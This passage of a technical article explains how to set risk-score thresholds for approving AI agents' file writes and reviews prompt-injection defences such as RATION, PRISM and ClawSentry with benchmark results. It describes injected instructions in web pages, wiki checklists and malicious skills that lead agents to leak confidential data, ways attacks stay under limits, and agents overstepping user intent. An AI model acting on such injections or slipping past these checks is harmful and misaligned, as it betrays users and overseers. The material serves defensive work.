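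In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that people had approved, and people blocked 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing for obviously dangerous commands.

People have more of an advantage in less obvious cases. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows what the instruction meant, whereas the classifier has to infer it. That is a good reason to save people's attention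 for questions about what they intended. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When nobody can answer

Many agents now work overnight or on a schedule. If the score reaches the threshold at 2 a.m., the approval request may sit unanswered until morning, so the policy needs a rule for what happens in the meantime.

A request that times out should be refused. If silence counted as approval, an attacker would only need to reach the agent while its user was asleep and unable to intervene. The software should also tell the agent that the request went unanswered, rather than that a person refused it. Otherwise the agent may abandon a good fix, and a risk score that counts refusals would rise even though nobody had refused.

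Refusing one write doesn't have to stop the session. The agent can continue with calls that don't need approval, and the software can save the proposed write for review in the morning. If the reviewer approves it then, the software should still check whether the file has changed, as it would for any other approval.

Some systems are designed to run without a human approver. Claude Code has a headless mode for scripts, which cannot prompt a user. It returns blocked actions to the agent as usual, but after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, it ends the process, whereas an interactive session would ask the user. This limit works like a simple risk score that counts only denials.

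Codex users can set the approval policy to "never". OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing agent then has nothing to review, because it only handles requests that would otherwise go to a person. A user who chooses "never" for an overnight job, expecting the reviewer to step in, is therefore relying on the sandbox alone.

Ending the process can leave a change half made, with the date code rewritten but its test still checking for the old behaviour. It can also undo the protection if a scheduler restarts the job automatically, since the new session starts with a risk score of zero and may fetch the same hostile page. A job that ended because of its risk score should stay stopped until someone has looked at it.

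Teams can avoid most of these problems by setting up an unattended agent so that it needs fewer approvals. The agent can work on a separate copy of the project, with no customer data and no network access beyond what the task needs, and the programmer can review the combined diff in the morning before merging it.

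## How should the threshold be set?

The threshold of 50 in the coding session was invented. To choose a real one, a team can list the events that would trigger a request, weigh the burden of asking against the possible harm, look at how high harmless sessions usually score, or start from the number of requests its reviewers can handle. These methods require different information and sometimes give different thresholds.

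### What a threshold means in events

In the coding session, fetching a web page added 30 points and reading a confidential file added 25. One such exposure never adds more than 30 points and two always add at least 50, so a threshold of 50 means "ask after any two exposures". A threshold of 31 or 42 means exactly the same. The rule changes only when the threshold moves past a total that the score can actually reach:

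| Threshold | A write needs approval after | Requests in the coding session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | Any one exposure | 2 |
| 26 to 30 | One web page, or two confidential files | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | Any two exposures | 1 |
| 51 to 55 | A web page and any other exposure, or three confidential files | 1 |
| 56 to 60 | Two web pages, or any three exposures | 0 |

With a threshold of 30, the programmer gets two approval requests, one for the test at step 4 and one for the date code at step 6. With 50, only the date code needs approval. With 60, nothing does, and the comment containing a customer's name goes into the project without review.

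Someone with no opinion about whether a threshold of 50 is better than 60 can usually say whether one web page and one customer file should be enough to trigger a request. A team can therefore list the combinations it cares about, decide which should trigger a request, and look for weights and a threshold that give those results.

Sometimes no such weights exist. Suppose the team wants a request after one web page and one confidential file, but not after two web pages or two confidential files. If a page is worth *w* points, a file *f* points and the threshold is θ, the team needs:

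w + f ≥ θ, 2w < θ, 2f < θ

Adding the last two conditions gives 2w + 2f < 2θ, so w + f < θ, which contradicts the first. The team can avoid this by counting each kind of exposure only once per session. The score then reaches 55 only if the agent has seen both kinds, so the team can set the threshold at 55.

The list of combinations grows quickly as a policy counts more kinds of event. If a detector's alert adds 15 points, a web page plus two alerts, a confidential file plus two alerts, and four alerts alone also reach a threshold of 50. A short program can generate the list, but somebody has to read it. If points decay, whether a combination reaches the threshold also depends on how recently each event happened, so this method works best for exposure points that don't decay.

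The list is much simpler in the system Fleming and colleagues propose, where only the riskiest tool counts. Their example threshold of 8.0 stops a firewall change, but lets an agent restore a database from a backup (7.0), read sales leads (3.0) or post to a chat channel (2.0) without approval. The person responsible for the database can tell from this list whether 8.0 is acceptable. Fleming and colleagues don't explain how they chose 8.0 or their second threshold, which is 0.6 for the model's uncertainty. The second is harder to judge because no list of tools corresponds to it.

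### When asking is worth its cost

A list of events doesn't say how much a request costs or how much harm it might prevent. A simple cost rule brings these in. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a write at this score is harmful
- *L*, the loss if a harmful write goes ahead
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful write
- *c*, the cost of asking, mainly the reviewer's time

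If the policy allows the write, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer still misses a harmful write with a chance of 1 − d, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Asking is cheaper when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose each approval request costs $1, roughly a minute of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, and the reviewer refuses 80% of harmful writes. If a bad change to a live service's settings would cost $2,000, asking for approval saves money on average once the chance of harm exceeds 1 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.0625%. If a bad edit to an ordinary source file would cost $20 to find and undo, the cutoff is 6.25%. Because these cutoffs differ by a factor of 100, a single threshold for both files would either interrupt the programmer over trivial edits or let through changes that should have been reviewed.

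Reviewers also refuse harmless writes, and then the agent has to redo work that was fine. If *r* is the chance of such a refusal and *w* is its cost, the rule becomes:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × r × w

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused about 14% of harmless requests even with the most helpful layout. If each mistaken refusal costs $5, these refusals add an average of about 70 cents to the cost of a request, and the cutoffs rise to about 0.11% and 10%.

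The same arithmetic gives a second cutoff, above which the policy should deny the write without asking. Denial stops every harmful write but costs $5 for every harmless one. With the numbers above, the cheapest decision is:

| Loss from a harmful write | Allow if the chance of harm is | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Below 0.11% | 0.11% to 0.82% | Above 0.82% |
| $20 | Below 10% | 10% to 40% | Above 40% |

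These results depend heavily on the reviewer. Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session. At that rate, asking is never the cheapest choice for the $2,000 file, so the policy should allow the write when the chance of harm is below about 0.25% and deny it above that. A team with inattentive reviewers therefore can't make asking worthwhile by adjusting the ask threshold, and should instead improve its requests, use a sandbox or set fixed denials.

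The reviewer's refusal rate can also fall as the number of requests grows, so *d* partly depends on the threshold the team is trying to calculate. The team can start with a guess, measure the refusal rate at the resulting number of requests, and calculate again.

### Turning points into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, so the team first has to calibrate the score by finding out how often writes at each score are harmful. In principle, the team can group past writes by score, have someone label each one, and calculate the harmful share of each group. If 3 of 2,000 writes with scores in the fifties were harmful, a write in that range has about a 0.15% chance of being harmful. That is high enough to justify a request for the $2,000 file but not for the $20 file.

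Harmful writes are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate, especially for the files where a good estimate matters most, because those files have the lower cutoff. At the 0.0625% cutoff, a group of 1,600 writes contains one harmful write on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that cutoff, a team would need about 4,800 labelled writes at that score, none of them harmful. For the 6.25% cutoff, it would need only 47.

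Planted attacks can supply more harmful examples, but they don't supply the chance of harm. They show what share of harmful writes reach a given score, whereas the cost rule needs the share of writes at that score that are harmful. Getting from one to the other requires the overall rate of attacks:

odds of harm at this score = overall odds of harm × (share of harmful writes with this score / share of harmless writes with this score)

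Suppose 40% of planted harmful writes have scores in the fifties, compared with 2% of harmless writes. A score in that range multiplies the odds that a write is harmful by 20. If one write in 1,000 is harmful overall, a write with this score has about a 2% chance of being harmful, and by the table of cheapest decisions the policy should deny a change to the $2,000 file without asking. If the overall rate is one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.02%, and the policy should allow the same change. Few teams know which of these rates is closer to their own, and a single attacker could change that rate overnight. Planted attacks may also score differently from real ones.

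Fleming and colleagues leave calibration of their model's uncertainty to future work. One method they suggest for estimating it is to run the model several times and measure how much its plans differ. This measures only consistency, so a model that misunderstands a request, or that an attacker has fooled, may appear certain because it produces the same bad plan every time. Disagreement becomes useful for setting a threshold only after someone has checked how often plans with a given level of disagreement were wrong.

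Even without calibration, a team can use the cost rule in reverse to work out what probability of harm a threshold implies. A team that wants to ask about the $2,000 file at a score of 30 is assuming that at least one such write in 1,600 is harmful (ignoring mistaken refusals). The team may not be able to prove this, but its members can discuss whether they believe it. The rule also shows that files where a harmful write would cost more need lower thresholds, whatever the exact probabilities are.

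### Using harmless sessions as a yardstick

Harmless sessions are much easier to collect than attacks, so a team can set its threshold just above the level that harmless sessions usually reach. Du and colleagues set the limits in RATION this way. A language model first sorts past requests by what the user wanted, with categories for coding tasks that include quick computations, web retrieval and project maintenance. For each harmless run in a category, the software counts all tool calls, tokens, and calls that change data or contact a third party. The category's limit for each count is the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of those runs stay at or below.

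To find the limit, the software sorts the n runs from lowest to highest total and takes the total at position 0.95 × n, rounded up. With 100 runs this is the 95th, so up to five runs can be above the limit. With fewer than 20 runs it is always the last, so the limit is the highest total on record.

About 5% of harmless runs exceed any given limit. The share that exceeds at least one of the three is between 5%, if the same runs exceed all of them, and 15%, if no run exceeds more than one. A run with many tool calls tends to use many tokens as well, so the true share is probably well below 15%.

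These percentages apply to the runs used to set the limit. New runs exceed it somewhat more often, because a small sample rarely includes the most extreme cases. If a new run resembles the old ones, its chance of exceeding a given limit is about 6% when the limit comes from 100 runs, 10% when it comes from 20, and 20% when it comes from only 4.

A team can apply the same method to a risk score by recording the highest score at which each harmless session proposed a write. Because scores move in jumps, the team may not be able to set the exact percentage of harmless sessions it interrupts. Suppose that among 200 harmless sessions, this highest score was 30 or less in 160, 55 in 25, and 60 in 15. A threshold of 55 interrupts 20% of them, a threshold of 60 interrupts 7.5%, and any higher threshold interrupts none, so the team can't choose 5%.

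Du and colleagues tested how much the choice of percentile matters on two benchmarks. One was the telecom part of DTap, a collection of attacks in simulated workplaces. The other was AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life:

| Limit | DTap telecom: attack success | DTap telecom: utility without attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
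| 80th percentile | 6.8% | 73.6% | 1.1% | 66.7% |
| 95th percentile | 6.4% | 72.7% | 1.4% | 63.3% |
| Maximum | 6.4% | 70.9% | 1.0% | 61.7% |

Attack success varied by less than half a percentage point on each benchmark. It varied by a similar amount when Du and colleagues repeated their main tests five times with the same settings (a standard deviation of 0.5 points on DTap telecom and 0.3 on AgentDyn). Utility fell slightly as the limits became looser, but looser limits are unlikely to reduce utility, so this is probably chance too. The gap between 66.7% and 61.7% on AgentDyn is about three of its 60 or so tasks.

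Thresholds can still matter, even though no setting of the counters could have made much difference on DTap telecom. Attack success there was 6.4% even with the counters switched off, because RATION's other rules had already stopped most attacks.

On AgentDyn, part of the test may have compared identical limits, because the 80th percentile, the 95th percentile and the maximum may often have been the same number. The width of the confidence intervals suggests that each of AgentDyn's three domains has about 20 tasks. Du and colleagues built the limits from four fifths of the tasks at a time, or about 16, divided among at least four categories. If each task ran once, a typical category had about four runs, and all three settings would equal the highest value among them.

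The comparison also leaves out how often harmless runs would interrupt a human reviewer, which would matter most to that reviewer. When a run exceeds a limit, RATION only makes the agent reconsider and then raises the limit by half, so a strict limit does little damage to utility. If a person had to review each of these cases instead, moving a given limit from the 95th to the 80th percentile would raise the share of harmless runs they had to review from about 5% to about 20%. Du and colleagues recognise this trade-off and suggest the 99th percentile for users who want fewer interruptions. That requires at least 100 runs in a category, because with fewer the 99th percentile is again just the maximum.

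The limits can catch an attack that makes a run unusually busy. Du and colleagues compared runs of the same AgentDyn requests with and without attacks, and the attacked runs used more tool calls and tokens. But an attack can also stay under the limit. If a task normally takes 8 calls and the limit is 20, a hijacked agent has 12 calls to spare, and leaking a file may take two.

Dividing tasks into categories reduces this slack. Attack success rose from 6.4% to 7.5% on DTap telecom and from 1.4% to 2.1% on AgentDyn when each domain had a single set of limits and permitted tools instead of one set per category. However, dividing tasks also leaves fewer runs to learn from in each category.

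The method also assumes that the past runs were harmless. Du and colleagues could be sure of this because they ran the tasks without attacks, but a company's logs may contain attacks that nobody noticed. This is a good reason to prefer a percentile to the maximum. If 3 of 100 logged runs were hijacked and made far more calls than the rest, the maximum would come from a hijacked run, but the 95th percentile would still be within the range of the harmless runs, with two of them above it.

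A team with no logs can generate them. Du and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent user requests, ran the agent on them, and set the policy from the results. Attack success changed by less than one percentage point on each of their four benchmarks, but utility without attacks fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB. The invented runs also determined which tools the agent could use, so the limits may not have caused the loss. Either way, synthetic sessions look good enough for a first trial but not for a policy that stops real work.

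### Starting from the reviewers' time

A threshold that escalates a small percentage of harmless writes can still produce far more requests than reviewers want to read. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 writes are harmful, and that the threshold escalates 80% of the harmful writes and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get about 508 requests, of which 8, or about one in 63, are justified. At half a minute each, reviewing all the requests takes more than four hours.

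This is the base-rate effect: when harmful cases are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps them. Better detection of harmful writes barely changes the proportion, while fewer false escalations change it a great deal:

| Harmful writes escalated | Harmless writes escalated | Requests | Justified requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 508 | 8 |
| 100% | 5% | 510 | 10 |
| 80% | 1% | 108 | 8 |
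| 50% | 0.5% | 55 | 5 |

The team can also do this calculation in reverse, starting with how many requests its reviewers can handle. If they can properly review 100 requests for every 10,000 writes, at least 90 of those requests will be harmless, so the threshold should be a score that only about 0.9% of harmless writes reach. The team needs only a log of ordinary work to find that score. It doesn't need to know how many writes are harmful, because they are too rare to affect the count.

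The method's simplicity is also its weakness, because a threshold that suits the reviewers may miss most attacks. The team has to run planted attacks to find out. If only a tenth of them reach the threshold, the score doesn't separate harmful writes from harmless ones well enough for any threshold to work, and the team has to adjust the weights before choosing one.

Requests also come in clusters. If a policy doesn't reset the score after an approval, every later write in that session needs approval too. Suppose 10,000 writes come from 500 sessions of 20 writes each, and 25 of the sessions pass the threshold before their first write. Only 5% of writes need approval, but all 500 requests go to the people running those 25 sessions, 20 per session. Long sessions make the clustering worse because they are more likely to pass the threshold and contain more writes. A team should therefore count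 requests per person as well as in total.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of ClawSentry, a run averaged about 28 events and nearly 4 requests for review by a model. A model can easily handle that many requests, but if they went to a person instead, someone who started 30 such runs in a day would get over 100. Ordinary work would probably produce fewer, because every test case contained a malicious add-on.

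When the cost rule calls for more requests than the reviewers can handle, it is better to raise the threshold for files where a harmful write costs $20 and keep it low for files where one costs $2,000. Raising it for every file would eliminate the most valuable requests along with the least valuable ones.

### Trying a threshold before enforcing it

The easiest way to test a threshold is to replay old sessions, which takes minutes. The software recalculates the risk score before each past write and counts how many approval requests thresholds of 30, 50 and 60 would have produced. The replay often turns up surprises, such as a harmless nightly job that would need approval for every write because it reads ten confidential files.

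Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial agent-monitoring product, describes a similar procedure for rules that a language model judges. An administrator picks recent sessions, the model labels each one as flagged or clean, and the administrator marks each label as right or wrong. The product saves these answers and tests later versions of the rule on the same sessions, so it is easy to tell whether a change helped. Repeated adjustments can fit the rule too closely to those particular sessions, so it is wise to keep some back for a final check. A random sample is also safer than a hand-picked one, since people tend to pick the sessions they remember.

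A replay can't show whether the reviewer would have refused a write, or what the agent would have done after a refusal. In the real session, the write went ahead and the work continued from there. If the policy had been on and the write had been refused, the agent might have tried another tool, given up, or produced a better version.

The next step is to run the policy on live sessions without enforcing it. Speakeasy recommends four stages:

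1. Log what the rule would catch, for a broad group of users.
2. Adjust the rule until most of its findings look real.
3. Start warning users or denying requests, but only for a small group.
4. Extend this to more people once it works as intended.

The same order suits a risk score. The small-group stage matters because it is the first chance to measure how people respond to the requests, including how many planted harmful writes they refuse. The score provides no protection during the logging stage, so fixed rules, such as those for git hooks and shell start-up files, should be in force from the start.

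It also helps to log the weights and the threshold with every decision. If somebody lowers the points for a web page from 30 to 20, a score of 50 from last month no longer means the same as a score of 50 today, and nobody can compare the two without the old weights.

### Separate levels for asking, denying and relaxing

The ask threshold should be lower for files where a bad change would cause a greater loss, and the event list makes it easy to choose each threshold. With the coding session's weights, a policy could require the agent to ask before changing a live service's settings once the score reaches 25, which happens after any one exposure, and before changing ordinary source files once it reaches 50, which happens after any two exposures.

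It makes sense to base the ask threshold on the whole score and the deny threshold only on the suspicion points. At 100 points, the agent has had at least four exposures, but it may simply be doing research. The programmer can still read the diff and find nothing wrong with it, so an automatic denial would throw away good work. Repeated attempts to reach a forbidden file are a much better reason to deny.

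Other responses can have their own thresholds, as in ClawSentry, which sets three on one score. Speakeasy can go further than denying a call and freeze the whole session until an administrator releases it. A freeze would suit a very high suspicion total, where the next call is as worrying as the last.

The ask and deny levels only differ if someone is there to answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ClawSentry ran unattended and treated calls as blocked if it would have held them for a person. Speakeasy's product also blocks the action when it can't show the user a warning to confirm. An ask threshold that a team chose for daytime requests becomes a deny threshold overnight, when nobody is there to answer, and it may need to be higher for harmless jobs to finish.

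If part of the score decays, the policy also needs a lower level for relaxing than for tightening. Suppose the suspicion points alone reach 60, the threshold is 50, and the points halve every 20 calls. After six quiet calls the score is below 50 and writes run freely again. One small alert then pushes it back over, and the programmer gets requests that seem to come and go at random. If the policy tightens at 50 but relaxes only at 30, the agent has to go 20 calls without another alert:

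```
if score >= 50:
    restricted = true
if score <= 30:
    restricted = false
```

A policy can lift restrictions at a lower score than the one that triggers them. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every minute. The software has to store whether the session is restricted, because a session with a score of 40 could be restricted or unrestricted. The approval request should explain the lower level, or the programmer will wonder why a score of 40 needs approval when the threshold is 50. If the score never falls, the lower level has no effect.

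### When the model or the tools change

A threshold fits the agent it was tested with. Du and colleagues ran attacks on two OpenAI models without any defence, and the results show how much a change of model can alter the risk:

| Benchmark | Attack success with GPT-4.1 | Attack success with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| DTap (travel tasks) | 50.8% | 53.3% |

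The DTap result is evidence against raising the threshold, although AgentDyn alone would suggest that reading a hostile web page had become harmless. A team that changes models should rerun its own planted attacks, using more than one kind, before it relaxes anything.

Limits based on past sessions also go out of date when the model or its tools change. A new model may make twice as many calls to do the same job, so that harmless runs exceed the old limits. If it makes half as many, an attacker can add more calls without exceeding them. If a new tool can edit ten files in one call, the number of write calls no longer measures how much the agent has edited.

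The team can't learn this from old logs, because the old model produced them. A new model or a major new tool should therefore go through the logging stage again, with the old threshold still in force. If the share of writes that need approval moves from 1% to 3%, the team can look at those sessions and decide whether the agent has become riskier or is only doing more.

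## Does limiting accumulated risk make agents safer in tests?

RATION, which limits how much an agent does during a task, sharply reduced successful attacks in tests by Du and colleagues. But most of the improvement came from limits on single actions, which need no running total. The tests also provide little evidence about a summed risk score, because RATION doesn't add its counts together.

RATION applies four kinds of control to each task:

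- *Limits on single actions* come from the user's request, such as emailing only a named person or transferring at most $200 at a time.
- *Limits on totals* also come from the request, such as sending at most three emails.
- *A tool list* permits only the tools that agents used in past harmless tasks of the same kind.
- *History-based thresholds* are the limits on calls and tokens that RATION sets from past harmless runs.

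Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, chooses the task's category and extracts the limits. It isn't given any of the web pages or files that the agent will read later, so an injection in them can't change the limits. Ordinary code then checks every call.

RATION blocks any call that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list, and tells the agent which rule it broke. If a call crosses a threshold, the agent only has to reconsider it and can propose it again if it still considers it necessary. The repeated call normally runs, because RATION has raised the threshold by half. With a threshold of 20 calls, an agent that proposes its 21st again can make 30 before RATION holds another.

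Du and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to process a request for a quote and email an acknowledgement to one named person. The agent also receives injected instructions to email the quote to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. RATION blocks the email because the user didn't name that recipient. The user's request doesn't rule out adding the auditor, but the extra actions take the agent over its threshold for calls that change data, so RATION holds the call and the agent drops the injected task.

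### RATION on four benchmarks

The tests compared RATION with an undefended agent and with 13 other defences that work outside the model. The DTap benchmark covers 14 domains, and an automated attacker wrote its injections. ASB puts agents in ten professional roles. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap and on the older GPT-4.1 for ASB, AgentDyn and AgentDojo, because GPT-5.4 already resisted nearly every attack on the last two.

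| Benchmark | Attack success: undefended → RATION | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Utility under attack rose on all four benchmarks, probably because an agent that ignores the injection is more likely to finish the user's task.

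When there are no attacks, RATION seems to reduce the agent's utility on AgentDyn. When Du and colleagues repeated the test five times, the undefended agent completed 69.3% of the harmless tasks on average and the agent with RATION completed 61.7%. The results varied by only about two points from run to run, so the loss is probably real for these tasks, but there are only about 60 of them, so it could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Du and colleagues describe utility without attacks as comparable to the undefended agent's, which is true of DTap.

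On the benchmark averages, none of the 13 rivals had both lower attack success and higher utility under attack. Some had lower attack success because they barely let the agent work. Tool Filter, which chooses a fixed set of tools before the agent reads anything untrusted, cut attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the harmless tasks. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded against Tool Filter, but the agent completed no tasks.

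Training the model to resist injections can work better than RATION. On AgentDojo, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, had an attack success rate of 1.9% and completed 82.2% of tasks under attack. The ordinary Llama model with RATION had an attack success rate of 3.4% and completed 51.7% of tasks. Du and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to the ordinary model's malformed tool calls. Adding RATION to the trained model lowered its attack success rate to 0.5%.

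The averages also hide weaker results for the kind of work in the coding session. DTap has one domain for coding and another for managing files, and attacks in both often succeeded despite RATION:

| Agent's model | Coding: undefended | Coding: RATION | Files: undefended | Files: RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 35.3% | 37.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 17.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% |
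| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.0% | 34.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.0% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 21.5% |

Two of the rival defenses stopped more attacks than RATION on the coding tasks with GPT-5.4. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with Twin Agent, which separates the agent that reads untrusted text from the one that calls tools, and 15.8% of the time with DataSentinel, an injection detector. With either defense, the agent also completed slightly more of the users' tasks under attack than it did with RATION.

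RATION's coding results are probably weaker partly because a tool for running commands gives it little to check, a limitation that Du and colleagues acknowledge. An email tool has a separate field for the recipient, so code can compare it with the name in the user's request. But a shell command is one long string of text, and the harmful part may be anywhere in it.

### How much the running totals contributed

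To find out which controls mattered, Du and colleagues switched them on one after another, on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks:

| Controls switched on | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| Limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
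| Plus limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Plus the tool list | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus history-based thresholds | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

Limits on single actions account for about 60% of the total reduction on AgentDyn and 70% on the telecom tasks. The history-based thresholds, the part of RATION most like a risk score, account for about 9% of it on AgentDyn and none of it on the telecom tasks.

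The thresholds came last in the test, so they could stop only the attacks that the other controls missed. On AgentDyn, they stopped about three quarters of those. They might have stopped many more if they had come first, but no test used the thresholds alone.

The thresholds also reduced utility under attack on AgentDyn, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Judging by its confidence intervals, the benchmark has about 560 attacked runs, which would mean that the thresholds stopped about 25 attacks from succeeding and about 35 tasks from being completed. The drop in utility is several times the usual variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. An agent that has to reconsider a call may give up a step that the task needed. Preventing the attacks is worth losing those tasks if the attacks would have leaked customer data, but not if they would have caused only a minor nuisance.

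The thresholds reduced attack success only in the test with GPT-4.1, an older model than the GPT-5.4 used in the telecom tests. The tasks and attacks also differed, so the difference in models may not be the reason, but this comparison provides no evidence that the thresholds stop attacks on newer models.

Among the controls that use session history, limits on totals reduced attack success the most, from 22.4% to 9.1% on AgentDyn. Unlike a risk score, a limit can come directly from the user's request, such as "send at most three emails", so nobody has to decide how many points an email is worth.

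The thresholds also differ from a risk score because they measure activity, not exposure. Reading forty confidential files counts the same as reading forty public ones, apart from any difference in tokens. The tests had no human approvers. The AgentDyn result therefore supports keeping running totals, but it doesn't show whether adding points for web pages and confidential files would flag the right write actions for a person to review.

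Running totals may also help when there is no attacker. In 12 web tasks, Du and colleagues made the requested page unavailable. The undefended agent did something unsafe in 10 of them, typically probing other addresses on the site that the user hadn't mentioned. It did so in 3 with the best rival defence in this test, and in none with RATION. In 18 tasks where a site refused requests for arriving too quickly, unsafe runs fell from 2 to none.

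The researchers credit the running counts, since each retry looks reasonable by itself and only the number of retries is unusual. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test with the counts switched off, so the tool list or the limits from the request may have contributed. They also measured task completion only in runs without errors, so an agent that gave up when the page was missing would have had a perfect safety record.

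Du and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to RATION, which generally succeeded more often than the standard ones.

### Omnigent's vendor review

The slow-burn demonstration by Sinha and Zaharia uses a summed score. Their agent reviews a company's suppliers every quarter. It fetches a checklist from a shared wiki, reads the supplier's documents and emails a summary to the reviewers. In the attacked version, someone has added a checklist step telling the agent to also send a copy to an outside address.

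Without a policy, the agent emailed the summary, including confidential prices, to the outside address. The demonstrators ran the receiving server on their own machine, so they could confirm that the data had been sent without relying on the agent's report. With the policy on, two documents at 30 points each raised the risk score to 60, past the threshold of 50, and the policy blocked the email.

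Reading the two documents raised the score to 60, and the attack itself, including fetching the poisoned checklist, added no points. A legitimate review that reads the same two documents also reaches 60, and the policy then blocks its summary even if it goes only to the company's reviewers. An attacker who needed only one document would get the email through at a score of 30.

Sinha and Zaharia recognise the problem with honest reviews and point out that the policy can ask for approval instead of blocking. But then every review of two or more documents needs approval, and the score doesn't help the approver tell an attacked review from an honest one. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it covers only one attack and no honest sessions, so it gives no error rate.

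They also claim that no rule about a single action could have caught this attack, but a rule that lets the agent send reports only to the company's review list would have caught it and still let honest reviews finish. Most of RATION's protection came from the same kind of limit on single actions. A score is more useful when the agent has to email many outside people and the company can't list them all in advance.

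### PRISM and the test of its session score

PRISM also keeps a summed score. Li describes the results so far as preliminary. They come from 110 cases that Li wrote by hand, 60 of them attacks. Many of these cases exercise only one component, so the best comparison uses 80 of them, with 44 attacks and 36 harmless cases. Li's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Configuration | Attacks blocked (of 44) | Harmless cases blocked (of 36) |
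|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 |
| Text patterns only | 18 | 8 |
| All checks inside the gateway, including the session score | 20 | 7 |
| Plus the scanner that can call a language model | 24 | 5 |
| Plus fixed rules for tools (full PRISM) | 42 | 5 |

Full PRISM blocked 95.5% of the attacks and 13.9% of the harmless cases. Adding the fixed rules for tools brought the biggest improvement, raising the number of blocked attacks from 24 to 42. The 80 cases include exactly 18 in which a caller misuses a tool, for example by calling a forbidden one or using someone else's session. The fixed rules handle all 18 correctly without any session history.

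The session score was added at the same time as the checks inside the gateway, and together they blocked two more attacks than text patterns did. Some of those checks are unrelated to the score, so even this small gain may not be due to it. Li lists removing the score, so that PRISM judges each message independently, among the most important component tests, but reports no result for it. The main reason to keep a score is to catch gradual escalation through repeated weak signals, which Li includes only as a planned case study.

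One result suggests that the score was useful. Li reports that PRISM could block some attacks hidden in tool results only after the scanner had raised the session's risk, so the score passed a warning from one step to a later one. However, a simple flag set when the scanner found something could have done that too.

### ClawSentry and the memory of refused actions

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry on larger benchmarks, including SkillsSafety, which most of them had also helped to create. The attacks arrive mainly through malicious *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install. Across five combinations of agent software and model, the attack success rate on SkillsSafety's 155 cases ranged from 33.5% to 49.7% without ClawSentry and from 9.1% to 15.0% with it. They took the figures without ClawSentry from the benchmark's publication, so differences between the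 two sets of runs could explain a little of the gap.

ClawSentry hardly affected harmless work. Agents with clean skills completed 98.7% of their tasks with ClawSentry and 100% without it. When a malicious skill was installed, ClawSentry lowered the completion rate by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points. The malicious skills themselves caused much of the drop in completed tasks. In a separate test on 60 cases, the agent completed 50.0% of tasks with a clean skill, 31.7% with a malicious one and 25.0% with a malicious one under ClawSentry.

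These results don't isolate the effect of ClawSentry's recent-risk signal, which is one of six signals in its score. ClawSentry also reviews each skill when an agent first uses it, before scoring any of the skill's actions.

The closest that Wang and colleagues came to isolating session history was a component test with Codex and GPT-5.4:

| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success | Tasks completed |
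|---|---|---|---|
| Full ClawSentry | 7 of 55 | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Without the review of new skills | 14 of 59 | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Without the memory of refused actions | 11 of 57 | 19.3% | 29.8% |

The memory of refused actions is a form of session history, and the result suggests that it helps. But a difference of about four attacks in samples this small could easily be chance. The memory is also a record of particular refused actions, not a score. The component test never switched off the recent-risk signal.

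In another test, Wang and colleagues compared ClawSentry with pattern rules that check each of Claude Code's calls separately. Attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time with no defence, 57.1% with the pattern rules and 8.6% with ClawSentry. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the rules' lack of session history. But ClawSentry also reviews skills and uses language-model reviewers, and either could explain much of the difference.

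These runs were unattended, so they don't test human approval. Wang and colleagues say the attacks were written without knowledge of ClawSentry's rules, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker who knew them.

### The missing experiment on file writes

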